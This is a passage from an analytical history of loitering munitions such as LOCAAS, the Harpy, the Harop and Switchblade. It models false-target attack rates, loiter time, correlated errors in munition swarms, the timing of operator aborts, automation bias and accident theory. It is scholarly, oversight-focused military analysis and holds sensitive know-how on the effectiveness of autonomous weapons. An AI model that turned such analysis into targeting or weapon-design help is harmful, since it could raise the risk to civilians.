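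Kish and colleagues also let the threshold change during the flight. Without a cap on false-target attacks, the best schedule allowed attacks on progressively weaker matches until, near the end, the weapon would attack every object it met. They call this tactic "go for broke", and it results from their measure of success, which gives no credit for an unused warhead. The varying threshold did at most 3.4 per cent better than a fixed one, so a designer would lose little by ruling the tactic out.

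### A smaller search area

The basic model assumes that planners have no idea where in the area the target is, but they often have a rough position. Kish and colleagues represent this with a target that is most likely to be at the centre of a circle and less likely further out, while misleading objects are equally common throughout. The weapon starts at the centre and works outwards.

In their example, the search radius is ten times the standard deviation of the target's position. At the best fixed threshold, the munition has a 61.5 per cent chance of hitting the real target and a 38.5 per cent chance of attacking a false one. With the same threshold and a radius of only two standard deviations, their formulas give about 57 and 25 per cent. The area beyond two standard deviations adds very little chance of finding the target, but it has as many false targets per square kilometre as the centre.

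In this case, a stricter threshold is a poor substitute for a smaller search area. If the planner keeps the wide radius and caps the chance of a false-target attack at 20 per cent, a fixed threshold has to be so strict that the munition rejects nearly everything it detects, and the chance of hitting the real target falls below 6 per cent. When Kish and colleagues let the threshold vary with distance, the best schedule switched the sensor off partway out, which amounts to searching a smaller area.

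Delay before launch has the opposite effect because the target can move. Gillen's *Cooperative Behavior Schemes for Improving the Effectiveness of Autonomous Wide Area Search* (2001) describes a satellite that detects a missile launch, a command aircraft that relays the position, and a patrol aircraft that flies there and releases the munitions while the launcher drives away. Because the launcher may have gone in any direction, the area where it could be grows with the square of the time. At 30 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere in 28 square kilometres after six minutes and in 113 after twelve. With α at 0.01 and R at 0.9, doubling the delay from six to twelve minutes raises the chance of a false-target attack from about 14 to 43 per cent. Marzolf, in *Time Critical Targeting*, judged the Air Force's sequence from detection to attack too slow to catch such targets before they hid again.

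### Loiter time and newcomers

In the model so far, a longer flight adds risk only because the weapon searches more ground. Gillen's munitions fly at 100 metres per second and scan a strip about half a mile wide, so each covers roughly five square kilometres a minute. After about 20 minutes, a munition has searched 100 square kilometres and must either search new ground, where the formula applies as before, or circle over ground it has already covered.

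A second pass over the same objects may add little risk. If the software rejected a combine harvester the first time, it will probably reject it again, because neither the harvester nor the target profile has changed. If it was going to accept the harvester wrongly, the weapon would probably have attacked on the first pass. Kress and colleagues instead assume that each look is independent. Under that assumption, a weapon that rejects a wrong object 80 per cent of the time has an 89 per cent chance of accepting it at least once in ten looks. Real weapons probably fall between these two cases. Jacques notes that target-recognition software works better from some angles than from others, so a pass from a new direction may produce a new error.

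Objects that arrive after the first pass create new chances of error, because the software has not yet rejected them. Suppose that misleading vehicles enter the area at random, on average one every two hours. The chance that at least one has arrived after t hours is 1 − e^(−0.5t). If the software wrongly accepts one newcomer in ten, the chance of a wrong attack on a newcomer is 1 − e^(−0.05t).

| Time over the area | At least one newcomer arrives | The weapon would attack a newcomer |
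|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 22% | 2% |
| 2 hours | 63% | 10% |
| 6 hours | 95% | 26% |

These times are close to the endurance of LOCAAS, the Harpy and the Harop. The last column is based on the assumption that the weapon sees every newcomer and has not already attacked something else. At an α of 0.01, six hours of waiting adds as much risk as searching 30 square kilometres of fresh ground. A small search area therefore doesn't make a long loiter time safe. For a weapon confined to ten square kilometres, newcomers over those six hours would account for three times as many expected errors as the first sweep.

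New arrivals in the search area also make pre-launch checks less reliable. An analyst can find farms and bus depots in photographs of the area, but the photographs can't show a convoy of refugees that will arrive four hours later. Because traffic varies, assuming a constant arrival rate will understate the risk at the end of a working day and overstate it at night. A longer loiter time could give an operator more time to call off an attack, but only if the operator has a communications link to the munition.

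### When the assumptions fail

The formula needs a value for α, and planners may not have a good one. Intelligence on enemy forces doesn't count tractors and other civilian objects that could be mistaken for targets, so Kish and colleagues are optimistic when they write that planners can take all the relevant parameters from that intelligence and the sensor's specification. In the 100-square-kilometre example, the chance of a false-target attack would be 5 per cent if the true rate were ten times lower than the planner thought, and 91 per cent if it were ten times higher.

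A handful of flight tests can't measure the rate precisely. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported Lockheed Martin's count of five successful LOCAAS flights. Even if each flight had covered the full 113 square kilometres of typical terrain without a wrong choice, the results would be compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a rate of about 0.005. At that rate, a full search would end in a false-target attack about once in four flights.

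An enemy can use decoys to raise both parts of the false-target rate, by adding misleading objects and by building them to match the target profile. An average of five perfect decoys in 100 square kilometres would raise α from 0.01 to 0.06 and the chance of a false-target attack from 39 to about 85 per cent. An attack on a decoy may hurt nobody, but the formula counts a decoy, a wreck and a crowded bus as the same error, so it can't be used to forecast civilian casualties. Jacques suggests modelling civilian vehicles as a separate type with its own density and chance of error, which would come closer to such a forecast.

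The model also treats errors at different objects as independent. Jacques shows why two munitions that meet the same object tend to err together. He imagines three types of misleading object, which make up 60, 10 and 30 per cent of the total and which the software wrongly accepts 5, 10 and 20 per cent of the time respectively. The average chance of error is therefore 10 per cent. If a first munition accepts an object of unknown type, the object is more likely to be of the most deceptive type, and a second munition's chance of error rises to 14.5 per cent. If the first rejects it, the second's chance of error falls to 9.5 per cent.

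### Errors that spread between munitions

Correlated errors matter because engineers hoped that munitions could check or help each other. An earlier RAND study found benefits from swarms that shared information, but Gillen points out that its battlefield contained no clutter or non-targets, so no munition could attack the wrong thing. He added false targets and tested cooperation using a program that Lockheed Martin had written to estimate LOCAAS's effectiveness. Eight munitions spent 20 minutes searching about 300 square kilometres that contained eight real targets, two other vehicles and scattered clutter.

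A munition that found a target reported it to the others. Each then decided whether to join the attack, based on its remaining fuel, the target's priority, whether it was already flying towards the target, and how many munitions had engaged the target. Gillen varied warhead power, software accuracy and battlefield layout. Cooperation helped most when one warhead was too weak to destroy a target. It helped somewhat when munitions tended to overlook targets, but could not make up for a high false-target attack rate.

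Sharing target positions also let one munition's error affect the others. If a munition mistook a piece of clutter for a target, it sent the clutter's position to the others, and any that responded left their planned search for a place with no real target. They flew widening figures of eight around that position until they attacked something or ran out of time. The error therefore concentrated munitions around an object that the software had already misidentified once.

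Jacques tried a more cautious form of cooperation, in which a second munition had to confirm a target before either could attack. Confirmation raised the chance of success from 14 to 38 per cent when the false-target attack rate was high, at 0.05, and the warhead destroyed its target half the time. It lowered the chance from 72 to 70 per cent when the rate was 0.005 and the warhead was stronger, because the second munition sometimes rejected a real target. A thesis from the same institute, *Investigation of Cooperative Behavior in Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, also found that confirmation greatly reduces the effective rate of false-target attacks.

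Confirmation probably works less well than in Jacques's simulation, which treats the two munitions' judgements as independent. Two independent munitions, each with a 10 per cent chance of error, would both be wrong about one object in 100. In his example with three types of object, two munitions would both be wrong about 1.45 in 100. He recommends sending munitions along different paths and from different directions, so that they are less likely to make the same error.

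Kress and colleagues also found that, without coordination, faster detection could reduce the number of targets their group of aircraft destroyed, because several aircraft committed to the same target before the first had hit it. Coordination prevented this, but it made the group less effective when enemy fire or breakdowns were frequent, since aircraft that skipped a target already claimed by another spent longer in danger.

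These effects add interactive complexity because one munition's detection or report changes what another does. They are mild examples because the analysts found them in models they had built themselves. A launch crew that could not see the messages between munitions would find such effects harder to spot.

The basic formula covers only error rates. If planners double a search area of uniform desert, they double the expected number of wrong attacks in a full sweep, but each is still an ordinary component failure. The system becomes more complex when the added ground contains something that can affect the weapon in a new way, such as another army's jammer or a burning depot whose smoke hides vehicles. Similarly, longer loiter time adds complexity only if the objects that enter the area in that time bring new kinds of interaction as well as more chances for misjudgment. Square kilometres and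 hours are therefore poor measures of complexity, and a small area around a road junction may be more complex than a large area of desert.

None of these calculations measures tight coupling. The formula gives the same probabilities whether the dive lasts two seconds or two minutes, because no one in the model can stop an attack. Kress and colleagues include the time between acquisition and impact, but their aircraft can't abandon an attack even when another aircraft has already destroyed the target.

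### What became of LOCAAS

FlightGlobal had reported that series production could begin by 2004, but LOCAAS was still in testing a year later. In a test in Florida on 21 October 2005, it flew more than 40 nautical miles in about 15 minutes, searched a planned area and reported on the targets it found. An operator took part over a data link. *Lockheed Martin Tests LOCAAS* (Aerospace News, 2005) quotes a Lockheed Martin vice-president as saying the test had shown that the operator could redirect the weapon.

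Military Periscope's *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)* lists the programme as cancelled. As with Tacit Rainbow, the cancellation alone doesn't show that false targets were the reason.

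## 2005 to 2015: an operator who can call off the attack

Lockheed Martin tested an operator link on LOCAAS in 2005. By then IAI was already offering the Harop, a camera-guided successor to the Harpy. Its operator could call off an attack by radio, which the original Harpy's crew could not do. A few years later, American soldiers in Afghanistan received the Switchblade, a much smaller munition with a similar abort function. The value of an abort option depends on how quickly a person can use it and on what the weapon does when no command arrives.

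### From the Harpy to the Harop

IAI had worked on a data link before. Defense Update's *Israel Unveils “Harop” Loitering Anti-Missile Drone* describes Cutlass, a 1999 project with the American firm Raytheon that combined the Harpy's airframe with new sensors and a data link with a range of up to 150 kilometres. In October 2005 a team led by the European missile maker MBDA offered the Harop to Britain as "White Hawk", but the Ministry of Defence insisted on an all-British team. Turkey was reportedly the first customer, also in 2005, according to Airforce Technology. IAI first showed the weapon publicly in India in 2009.

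Accounts differ on whether the Harop kept the Harpy's radar seeker. Defense Update reports that IAI kept the seeker and added a camera. The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022), which IAI helped to prepare, reports that the camera replaced the seeker. The second account is more likely because IAI's sales brochure, *HAROP* (2025), lists a camera for visible light and infrared as the only sensor. The brochure also lists a much wider target class than the Harpy's, including tanks, command posts, supply depots and uncrewed boats. IAI left a person to identify these targets.

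The Harop flies to its loiter area by itself, while an operator in a ground shelter periodically checks its position and status. An operator with several Harops in the air selects one to search and attack, and monitors the others. The operator directs the selected Harop to the target area, chooses a target on the video feed and starts the attack. If the situation changes during the dive, the operator can abort, and the Harop can attack something else within its nine-hour loiter time.

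The operator can call off the attack only where the link reaches. The Aviationist gives the link a range of about 200 kilometres, while Defense Update says the Harop can reach targets more than 1,000 kilometres away. If both figures are right, the weapon can fly far beyond the point where its operator can stop it, unless something relays the signal. IAI also had to adjust the communication channels for the ship-launched version it announced in 2017. At sea, the launching ship keeps moving and has no relays on land.

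IAI is vague about how late an operator can abort. The brochure sets no time limit. An IAI source told Vayu Aerospace's *IAI's family of loitering attack systems* that the Harop can abort "seconds before striking". Janes quotes the company as promising control of the smaller Mini Harpy "up to the last moment".

The Harpy has one abort rule of its own. The Aviationist reports that it breaks off its attack if the radar stops transmitting. The rule saves the warhead when the target is lost, but it does not check whether the radar was the right target.

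### Switchblade

The Switchblade began as an unarmed camera drone. In 2004 the US Army asked AeroVironment, an American drone maker, for a small aircraft that a gun could fire over the battlefield to show whether shells were hitting their targets. *Switchblade*, a company history (Moncourtois and Hush, 2020), traces the armed version to a 2006 Air Force contract. The Army assessed the weapon in 2010 and fielded it in 2012.

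It weighs 2.5 kilograms and has a range of up to 10 kilometres. William Nichols, who ran the Army's programme, told C4ISRNET that crews don't use it like a reconnaissance drone, flying it around an area to look for a target. Squads launch it at something they already have reason to attack, such as a mortar behind a hill. The Army therefore didn't use it as a search-and-strike weapon, but it raises the same questions about stopping an attack.

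The operator confirms the target on live video, then sends a command that arms the weapon and locks its trajectory onto the target. AeroVironment (2011) said in its contract announcement that the operator could call off the strike even after arming, but did not say how late. According to Nichols, an operator who pulls back on the joystick at least four seconds before detonation makes the missile climb out of its dive, and can then choose another target or detonate the missile in the air.

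GlobalSecurity.org's *Switchblade* reproduces Army requirements from January 2022 that include the same four-second figure. For the larger Switchblade 600, ASDNews' *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (2020) repeats the maker's claim that operators can abort "at any time". That can't be literally true, because a diving aircraft needs some time to pull up.

Those requirements also suggest that only a small part of a dive may be useful to the operator. At minimum, the Army requires that the operator be able to recognise a person from 250 metres by day. The small Switchblade covers that distance in 5.6 seconds at its dash speed of 100 miles an hour, so an operator who recognises a bystander only then has 1.6 seconds left before the four-second deadline. The Army's more ambitious target, recognition from 500 metres, would leave about seven seconds. The camera may do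 better than the minimum, and a slower approach leaves more time.

Nichols also gave rare evidence from combat, saying that calling off a Switchblade had prevented civilian casualties on more than a dozen occasions when mortars and similar weapons could have caused them. He was promoting his own programme, and he did not say how many Switchblades were launched or how often an operator noticed a civilian too late. He also said that the Switchblade let troops fire where nearby civilians would otherwise have ruled it out. Troops might not have attacked in those places without it, so the comparison with mortars may overstate the weapon's benefit to civilians.

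### What happens if nobody acts

Operator approval and a time-limited veto can look alike on a control panel, but if the operator does nothing, the attack goes ahead only under the veto. Cummings and Guerlain's *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool* uses a ten-level scale of automation that, like Sharkey's, separates the two.

Approval and veto both depend on a person. Before launch, someone also stores rules in the weapon for when to end the mission automatically and what to do if the link is lost.

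| Arrangement | How it works | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before the attack | The operator must authorise the target | The weapon keeps circling |
| Veto during the attack | The operator can stop an attack that has begun | The attack goes ahead |
| Automatic end of mission | A stored rule ends the flight when time, fuel or battery runs low | The weapon lands, crashes or destroys itself, depending on the rule |
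| Loss-of-link default | A stored rule takes over when contact is cut | The weapon carries on, gives up or destroys itself, depending on the rule |

The operator of a Harop or a Switchblade must approve an attack and can still call it off during the dive. A distracted operator therefore delays the attack if the dive hasn't started, but lets it continue if it has.

The Aviationist reports that the operator of a Mini Harpy picks the target when the weapon uses its camera, but that the radar seeker can select a target by itself, leaving the operator with only a veto. An operator who switches between the two has to remember which is active, because doing nothing prevents an attack only when the camera is in use. IAI also lists fully autonomous operation as an option.

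A munition that has not attacked by the end of its flight creates a different problem. IAI gave the Harpy and the Harop no landing gear or parachute, to save weight and cost. If a Switchblade finds no target before its battery runs low, the operator can destroy it in flight, according to *AeroVironment Switchblade*, an entry in an online missile reference. IAI's small quadcopter munition, the Rotem, can fly back to its operator with its warhead made safe.

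In a comment on an article by Bode and Watts on the Red Cross's law and policy blog, a reader argued that a weapon that can't return gives its operator a reason to accept a doubtful target rather than waste the weapon. The reader offered no evidence that operators behave this way, but the incentive resembles the one behind the "go for broke" tactic in Kish and colleagues' calculations, which gave no credit for an unused warhead.

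Many reusable drones return to base or make an emergency landing when they lose contact, as Inside Unmanned Systems' *Future Force* notes. A munition without landing gear has worse choices:

- If it carries on with a dive, nobody can stop a mistaken attack.
- If it gives up and pulls away, it may remain in the air with a live warhead and no one in control.
- If it destroys itself, the fragments fall on whoever is below.

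The best default for when the link is lost may therefore change during the flight. While the weapon is still searching, it can circle and try to regain contact at little risk. For the dive, the designer has to weigh the chance that the operator chose the target correctly against the chance that the operator was about to abort. IAI's brochure and AeroVironment's 2011 announcement both advertise the ability to abort, but neither gives the weapon's default. Commanders have a reason to prefer a weapon that continues its attack without the link, because an enemy who can interrupt the link could otherwise stop every attack. This problem became acute in Ukraine.

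### Enough time to stop a dive

An abort option is useful only if the command takes effect before impact. The link delay, the time to notice a problem and the time to decide what to do about it must together be shorter than the time left:

link delay + time to notice + time to decide < time left before impact

The link delay includes the time the picture takes to reach the operator and the time the command takes to reach the weapon. The time left runs from when the problem becomes visible, which may be well after the dive starts. If the weapon needs a few seconds to pull up, those seconds also reduce the time left.

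Suppose that a dive lasts 20 seconds, the link delay is one second, and the operator needs 14 seconds to notice a problem and decide to abort. These numbers are illustrative, but a 20-second dive is plausible because a vertical dive from about 2,300 metres would take that long at 225 knots, the top speed that The Aviationist gives for the newer Harpy. An operator watching one weapon would stop the attack after 15 seconds, with five seconds to spare.

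Now suppose that three weapons start to dive at the same moment and the operator has to deal with them one after another.

| Dive | Operator decides after | Abort takes effect after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 seconds | 15 seconds | Stopped |
| Second | 28 seconds | 29 seconds | Hit 9 seconds earlier |
| Third | 42 seconds | 43 seconds | Hit 23 seconds earlier |

If the weapon also needed four seconds to pull up, even the first abort would succeed with only one second to spare. Without that delay, the operator would have to handle each dive in just over six seconds to stop all three.

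Spacing out the attacks helps, but if new dives still start faster than the operator can abort them, the delay grows until an abort comes too late. If the dives start 12 seconds apart, for example, the operator stops the second 17 seconds after it begins and the third after 19. The fourth abort takes 21 seconds, one second too long.

The Harop's procedure largely avoids this queue because an operator selects one weapon at a time to attack. The others have not begun to dive, so they simply keep circling while they wait. The danger returns if several weapons can start an attack on their own and only one person can call them off.

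### Experiments on supervising several weapons

The assumption that an operator handles one problem at a time has support from research on drones. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, write that people can switch quickly between complex tasks but solve only one at once, so the rest form a queue. They started from an existing formula for the number of vehicles one person can control:

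number of vehicles = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time is how long a person needs to restore acceptable performance. If each vehicle can go two minutes without attention and then needs 30 seconds of it, one person can control five.

Cummings and Mitchell added waiting time to the interaction time. A vehicle waits while the operator helps another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. If these waits average 30 seconds in the same example, one person can control only three vehicles.

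In one simulation, a single operator supervised four drones attacking air defences. The drones followed planned routes by themselves, while the operator changed plans when something unexpected happened and gave the commands to arm and fire. Accounting for the time drones spent waiting for the operator lowered the predicted number of vehicles one person could control by up to 67 per cent. The largest cause of delay was failure to notice a problem. Even with a highly automated system in which the operator stepped in only for exceptions, the prediction fell by 36 per cent.

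That result matters for a veto because a person with a veto also has to intervene only when something is wrong. Automation shortens the queue of routine tasks, but the operator may still overlook a case that needs attention. The percentages describe predicted capacity in a simulation and can't be converted into a rate of missed aborts.

Other experiments involved the Tactical Tomahawk, a later land-attack version of the missile, which operators can redirect in flight. Cummings and Guerlain report that the US Navy expected to launch as many as 128 missiles in one strike and wanted some to circle until a new target appeared. In *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*, Cummings (2004) tested 42 Navy personnel on a simulated control station. One screen showed missiles and targets on a map. The other had a table for choosing which missile to redirect, and a chat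 window through which a superior asked questions, such as how many missiles would have hit their targets by a certain time.

The experimenters repeatedly told participants to put redirecting missiles first and answering chat last, but many answered the chat first anyway. Cummings classed people as "chatty" if they were still replying ten seconds after an alert to redirect a missile, and found that they had lower overall scores. The correlation was moderate (−0.29), with chattiness accounting for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. She had not planned this analysis and calls it exploratory. Still, a ten-second delay would use up half of the 20-second dive in the example, and these participants knew that someone was watching their performance.

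In simulated Tomahawk control, Navy personnel performed significantly worse when they supervised 16 missiles than when they supervised 8 or 12. Air traffic controllers' performance declines similarly with 17 aircraft, compared with 10 or 11. The missile operators were planning new routes during long flights, so the result doesn't mean that one person could veto a dozen attacks in the last 20 seconds of each.

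Better displays can recover some of the lost attention. *Dynamic Operator Overload* describes a model that uses an operator's eye movements to predict when they will fail to protect a drone from a hazard. Alerts based on the model halved the damage to the drones in the simulation. Similar alerts could help an operator notice a bad attack sooner, if the software can identify which attacks are bad.

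### Over-reliance on the computer's choice

The time condition assumes that the operator will eventually notice a mistake. An operator who trusts the software may never notice one, however long the dive lasts. Researchers use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a computer's answer even when other information contradicts it.

Cummings and Guerlain tested for automation bias before the Navy had a working control station for the new Tomahawk. They trained 64 engineering students for about an hour and a half, then asked them to choose missiles for new targets from a printed table. One version of the table gave only the data, and the other also marked recommended choices with icons. The recommendations did not necessarily improve performance, and the test revealed a potential for automation bias. The designers therefore kept automation to a minimum in the decision to redirect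 a missile. Students working from paper are a rough substitute for a trained crew, but the test isolated the effect of the recommendations.

Time pressure could make over-reliance worse. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues tested whether people planning missile strikes would rely more on automation when they had less time. The participants used it more often, but their overall way of solving the problem did not change significantly. Greater use is not necessarily over-reliance, since asking a computer for help is sensible when it is right.

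Training doesn't remove the problem. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the design of controls and displays contributes to automation bias even among pilots. It recommends keeping designs consistent and clearly warning existing users when an upgrade changes them. This matters for IAI's weapons because, according to The Aviationist, the Harpy and Harop share a control shelter and nearly all their training. If a later upgrade allowed the software to propose targets or start attacks, operators using a familiar control panel could miss the change in what they have to do.

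In their Red Cross article, Bode and Watts cite this research to support their doubts about operators' control of loitering munitions. Their inference comes from studies of other kinds of automation, not from tests with munition crews. It is more convincing when software proposes the target than when the crew finds it by eye, though a crew that finds the target by eye can still become attached to its first judgement.

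### More slack and more connections

A working link to the operator loosens tight coupling because a person can interrupt an attack that would otherwise run to its end. Most of the time to do so comes before the dive. If a Harop circles for nine hours and dives for 20 seconds, its operator has 1,620 times as long before the dive as during it. Using that time to look from several angles, or to wait until a street is empty, helps a crew more than a few extra seconds at the end would.

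But the slack exists only while someone is watching. Israel Defense's *Successful Flight Demonstrations for IAI's HAROP Loitering Munitions* describes flights in which the Harop circled for several hours until the operators selected a target. These flights don't show that an operator can stay attentive for that long. Cummings and Mitchell note that boredom, as well as overload, can reduce people's awareness of a situation, and that an operator may then take seconds to minutes to notice a problem. An operator who checks on a circling Harop only occasionally may miss a family that entered a building an hour before the attack.

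The link also raises interactive complexity, because it adds parts that can fail together. It normally carries both the picture and the abort command, so if it breaks, the operator can neither see a mistake nor correct it. IAI advertises the Harop as immune to satellite navigation jamming, but that immunity only helps the weapon determine its position and doesn't protect the operator's link.

Under the Army's requirements for small munitions, one control unit must communicate with several missiles, so a fault in that unit can disable the veto over all of them. The unit must also be able to hand a missile in flight to another unit, and during the handover each crew might believe that the other is in charge. A missile must disarm itself when the operator waves it off. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes the safety of an aborted attack depend on a second mechanism that nobody on the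 ground can inspect.

These parts could combine in a system accident. Suppose a munition starts its dive and passes behind a hill, which breaks the link for several seconds. The display keeps showing the last picture, an empty road. The operator is answering a message about another weapon and doesn't notice that the picture has frozen. A bus comes round the bend, and the munition continues its dive because that is its default when the link is lost. A short break in the link, a frozen picture or a busy operator would probably do no harm alone, and the default may have been the right choice for most attacks. Together they prevent the operator from calling off the attack, while the display shows no sign of a problem.

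Whether the abort option reduces overall risk depends on how the crew uses it. It adds a great deal of slack and only a few connections when one operator controls one munition with a clear picture and a slow approach. If one person has to veto many short dives, the connections multiply and almost no slack remains. Designers can avoid much of this loss of slack by requiring approval before each dive, so that an overloaded operator delays attacks instead of letting them through.

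## 2014 to 2024: accident theory applied to autonomous weapons

In October 2014 John Borrie, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), gave a talk in New York on catastrophic accidents in complex systems and the human control of weapons. He asked how an autonomous weapon might harm people its users never meant to attack, while diplomats were mostly debating who would be responsible if one attacked unlawfully.

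Two papers from 2016 apply Perrow's accident theory to autonomous weapons. Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* compares weapons that choose their own targets with similar weapons that wait for a person's approval. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents* names no author, but scholars who cite it credit Borrie. Both papers conclude that careful design can make accidents with autonomous weapons rarer but can't rule them out.

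The two papers are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Scharre thanks Borrie for his comments and took part in UNIDIR's expert meeting, and UNIDIR cites Scharre's report. Both papers also rely on analogies, mainly with reactors, aircraft and air-defence missiles, because few autonomous weapons existed and there was little record of their use.

### Predicting behaviour and correcting failures

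Scharre divides control over an autonomous machine into the operator's ability to predict what it will do in its surroundings, including when it will fail, and the ability to correct it when it does something unexpected. Strength in one ability can make up for weakness in the other. For example, nobody could recall the torpedo from a CAPTOR mine, but the Navy could predict fairly well what would set the mine off.

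The difficulty of predicting a system's behavior corresponds roughly to Perrow's interactive complexity. The more ways a machine's parts can affect one another and their surroundings, the harder it is to foresee the results. Scharre gives the example of eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computers all shut down as they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The line's location was well known, but testing had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software.

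According to Scharre, complex machines may work well almost all the time, which makes it hard to find the conditions under which they fail. He cites a study of image-recognition software that generally identified objects about as well as people do. The researchers found pictures that looked like static or wavy lines to a person, but that the software labelled as animals or other objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. An operator who had watched the software classify ordinary photographs would have had no reason to expect these errors.

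Tight coupling leaves little time to correct a fault. Scharre compares a person who approves each attack to the circuit breakers that suspend trading on a stock exchange when prices fall too fast. Waiting for approval puts a pause between attacks, so a fault has less chance to spread before someone understands it.

Neither match is exact. A planner who underestimates the number of tractors in a search area will predict the weapon's behaviour badly, even if the system is not complex. UNIDIR calls machine-learning systems "tightly coupled" partly because many of them depend on a single opaque network. This dependence is a feature of the software's design, and in Perrow's terms it is closer to a common-mode link than to a shortage of time.

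### Damage potential

Scharre defines damage potential as the harm a failing system could do before a person can correct it. It depends on the inherent hazard, meaning what the task and surroundings put at risk, and on how long it takes to correct the failure. For weapons, he adds the speed of attacks, the amount of ammunition and the distance the weapon can travel.

He illustrates the idea with four anti-radar weapons, two of them hypothetical. All four could use the same seeker and software, and in each case the software misidentifies friendly or civilian objects as enemy radars.

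| Weapon | Human decision | Likely extent of the error |
|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | A person fires at a known or likely radar | One wrong attack, close to the intended target |
| Harpy | A person chooses an area | One wrong attack, anywhere in a wide area |
| Drone that asks for approval | A person approves each radar | One wrong attack or a few, until the person stops approving |
| Drone that attacks by itself | A person chooses an area | Wrong attacks until its missiles run out |

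Because the seeker and software are the same, the differences come from the weapon's other features. Three are settings: the search area, the loiter time and whether a person can stop an attack. The fourth is ammunition, which a user cannot change on a loitering munition.

Damage potential overlaps with tight coupling, since both depend on the time available for correction. Perrow's chart does not include inherent hazard. He considered the possible scale of a catastrophe separately and, as Scharre notes, recommended weighing it against the drawbacks of doing without the system. A weapon could therefore be complex and tightly coupled but do little harm because it has a small warhead and searches an empty range. Target class affects hazard as well as complexity. Scharre considers a weapon that targets people more dangerous to civilians than one that targets only tanks or radars.

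### One warhead, many munitions

In Scharre's worst case, an autonomous weapon repeatedly attacks friendly forces or civilians until it runs out of ammunition. A loitering munition can't do this, and Scharre acknowledges that a malfunctioning Harpy can hit at most one wrong target.

This limit also changes his case for keeping a person involved. He argues that an operator may not prevent the first mistake but can stop it from becoming a series. A munition with a single warhead can strike only once, so the operator has to prevent the first mistake, which is harder, or stop the next launch.

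Scharre's argument applies better to a whole stock of munitions than to a single one. He uses "aggregate damage potential" to mean the harm that all weapons of one type could do if they failed at the same time. Such a failure is possible because identical weapons tend to share software flaws. Soldiers make mistakes too, but thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same one.

A shared fault can make the worst case much worse without changing the average number of errors. Suppose an army launches 40 munitions, each with a 5 per cent chance of attacking a false target. If the errors are independent, the army should expect two wrong attacks, and the chance of ten or more is below one in 10,000. Now suppose instead that there is a 5 per cent chance that an error in their shared target profile makes all 40 attack false targets, and that otherwise none does. The average is still two, but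 the chance of 40 wrong attacks is one in 20. Real munitions would fall between these two cases, since even a shared error causes harm only where something triggers it.

Each launch is a separate decision, so a crew that learns of the fault can stop launching. But Scharre points out that it may be impossible to recall the Harpies already in the air. At a given launch rate, their number depends on loiter time. If crews launch four munitions an hour and each circles for 2.5 hours without finding a target, ten are in the air at once. With a loiter time of nine hours, there would be 36. For an army that launches many munitions without links, a longer loiter time raises aggregate damage potential as well as the risk from each munition.

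An expendable munition has one advantage over a reusable drone, because launching it already amounts to a decision to use force. Scharre thinks commanders might send an autonomous drone on patrol during a crisis, before any fighting, where it could start a war without a human deciding to. They can't use a Harpy this way because it does not come back.

### Two aircraft and a missile battery

The closest real evidence in Scharre's report comes from the Patriot, an American air-defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In March, its software misidentified a British Tornado as an anti-radar missile, and the electronic system that should have identified the Tornado as friendly also failed. The Patriot's crew had to approve the attack, but they accepted the software's identification and fired, killing both airmen aboard the Tornado.

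In the second case, on 2 April, a Patriot battery picked up a false ballistic missile track, probably because of electromagnetic interference. After the Tornado accident, commanders had kept the batteries on standby to prevent automatic firing. The operator brought this one to "ready" in case the missile was real. The battery then fired because it was in automatic mode, which the operator had forgotten or did not know. The interceptor hit an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Army investigators could not establish why the interceptor had flown towards the aircraft.

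Scharre presents both as normal accidents, but only the second fits Perrow's definition well. In that case, interference, an unnoticed mode and an unexplained interceptor path combined in a way that nobody seems to have foreseen. Perrow did not count accidents that followed from large, avoidable mistakes as normal accidents. In the Tornado case, exercises had repeatedly shown that the identification system performed poorly, and Scharre himself writes that this failure and the crew's excessive trust were preventable.

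The two shootdowns made up 18 per cent of the Patriot's 11 engagements in that campaign, which makes the system look dangerous. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties past 60 batteries, and a Defense Science Board task force counted the possible encounters in the millions, so the rate per encounter makes it look very safe. Neither rate would be a sensible estimate for a loitering munition, which searches for targets in places its crew can't see.

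Human approval didn't stop a Patriot from shooting down the Tornado, but operators regained control after each accident. Scharre argues that a Patriot could have shot down many more aircraft if nobody had been able to halt it.

### Three weapons on the chart

UNIDIR considers it likely that autonomous weapons will be both complex and tightly coupled, but doesn't distinguish between types of munition. Scharre does compare the four anti-radar weapons, but ranks them by damage potential. Neither paper includes measurements for munitions like those that Sammarco sought for computer systems and that Wolf and Berniker made for chemical plants. The placement that follows is therefore new reasoning from Perrow's markers rather than a published finding, and it gives only a relative order.

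The three configurations are a radar-seeking weapon without a communications link, such as the Harpy; a weapon without a link that searches a wide area for vehicles; and a camera-guided munition whose operator approves each strike. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz describes a vehicle-seeking weapon that flies to an area, compares what its sensors detect with the Russian tanks it was trained to recognise, and continues past everything else until it finds one.

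| Perrow's marker | Radar-seeker, no link | Vehicle-seeker, no link | Operator approves each strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity | Few transmitters close together | Traffic, wrecks and smoke close together | The same crowded ground |
| Common-mode links | Shared list of signals | Shared recognition software | One link for video and commands |
| Feedback | An attack makes other radars switch off | A burning vehicle confuses the next sensor | The same fires, but a person may recognise them |
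| Indirect information | Crew sees nothing after launch | Crew sees nothing after launch | Crew sees a video image |
| Limited understanding | Engineers can read the list | Engineers can't fully trace the software's logic | Small if the operator finds the target by eye |
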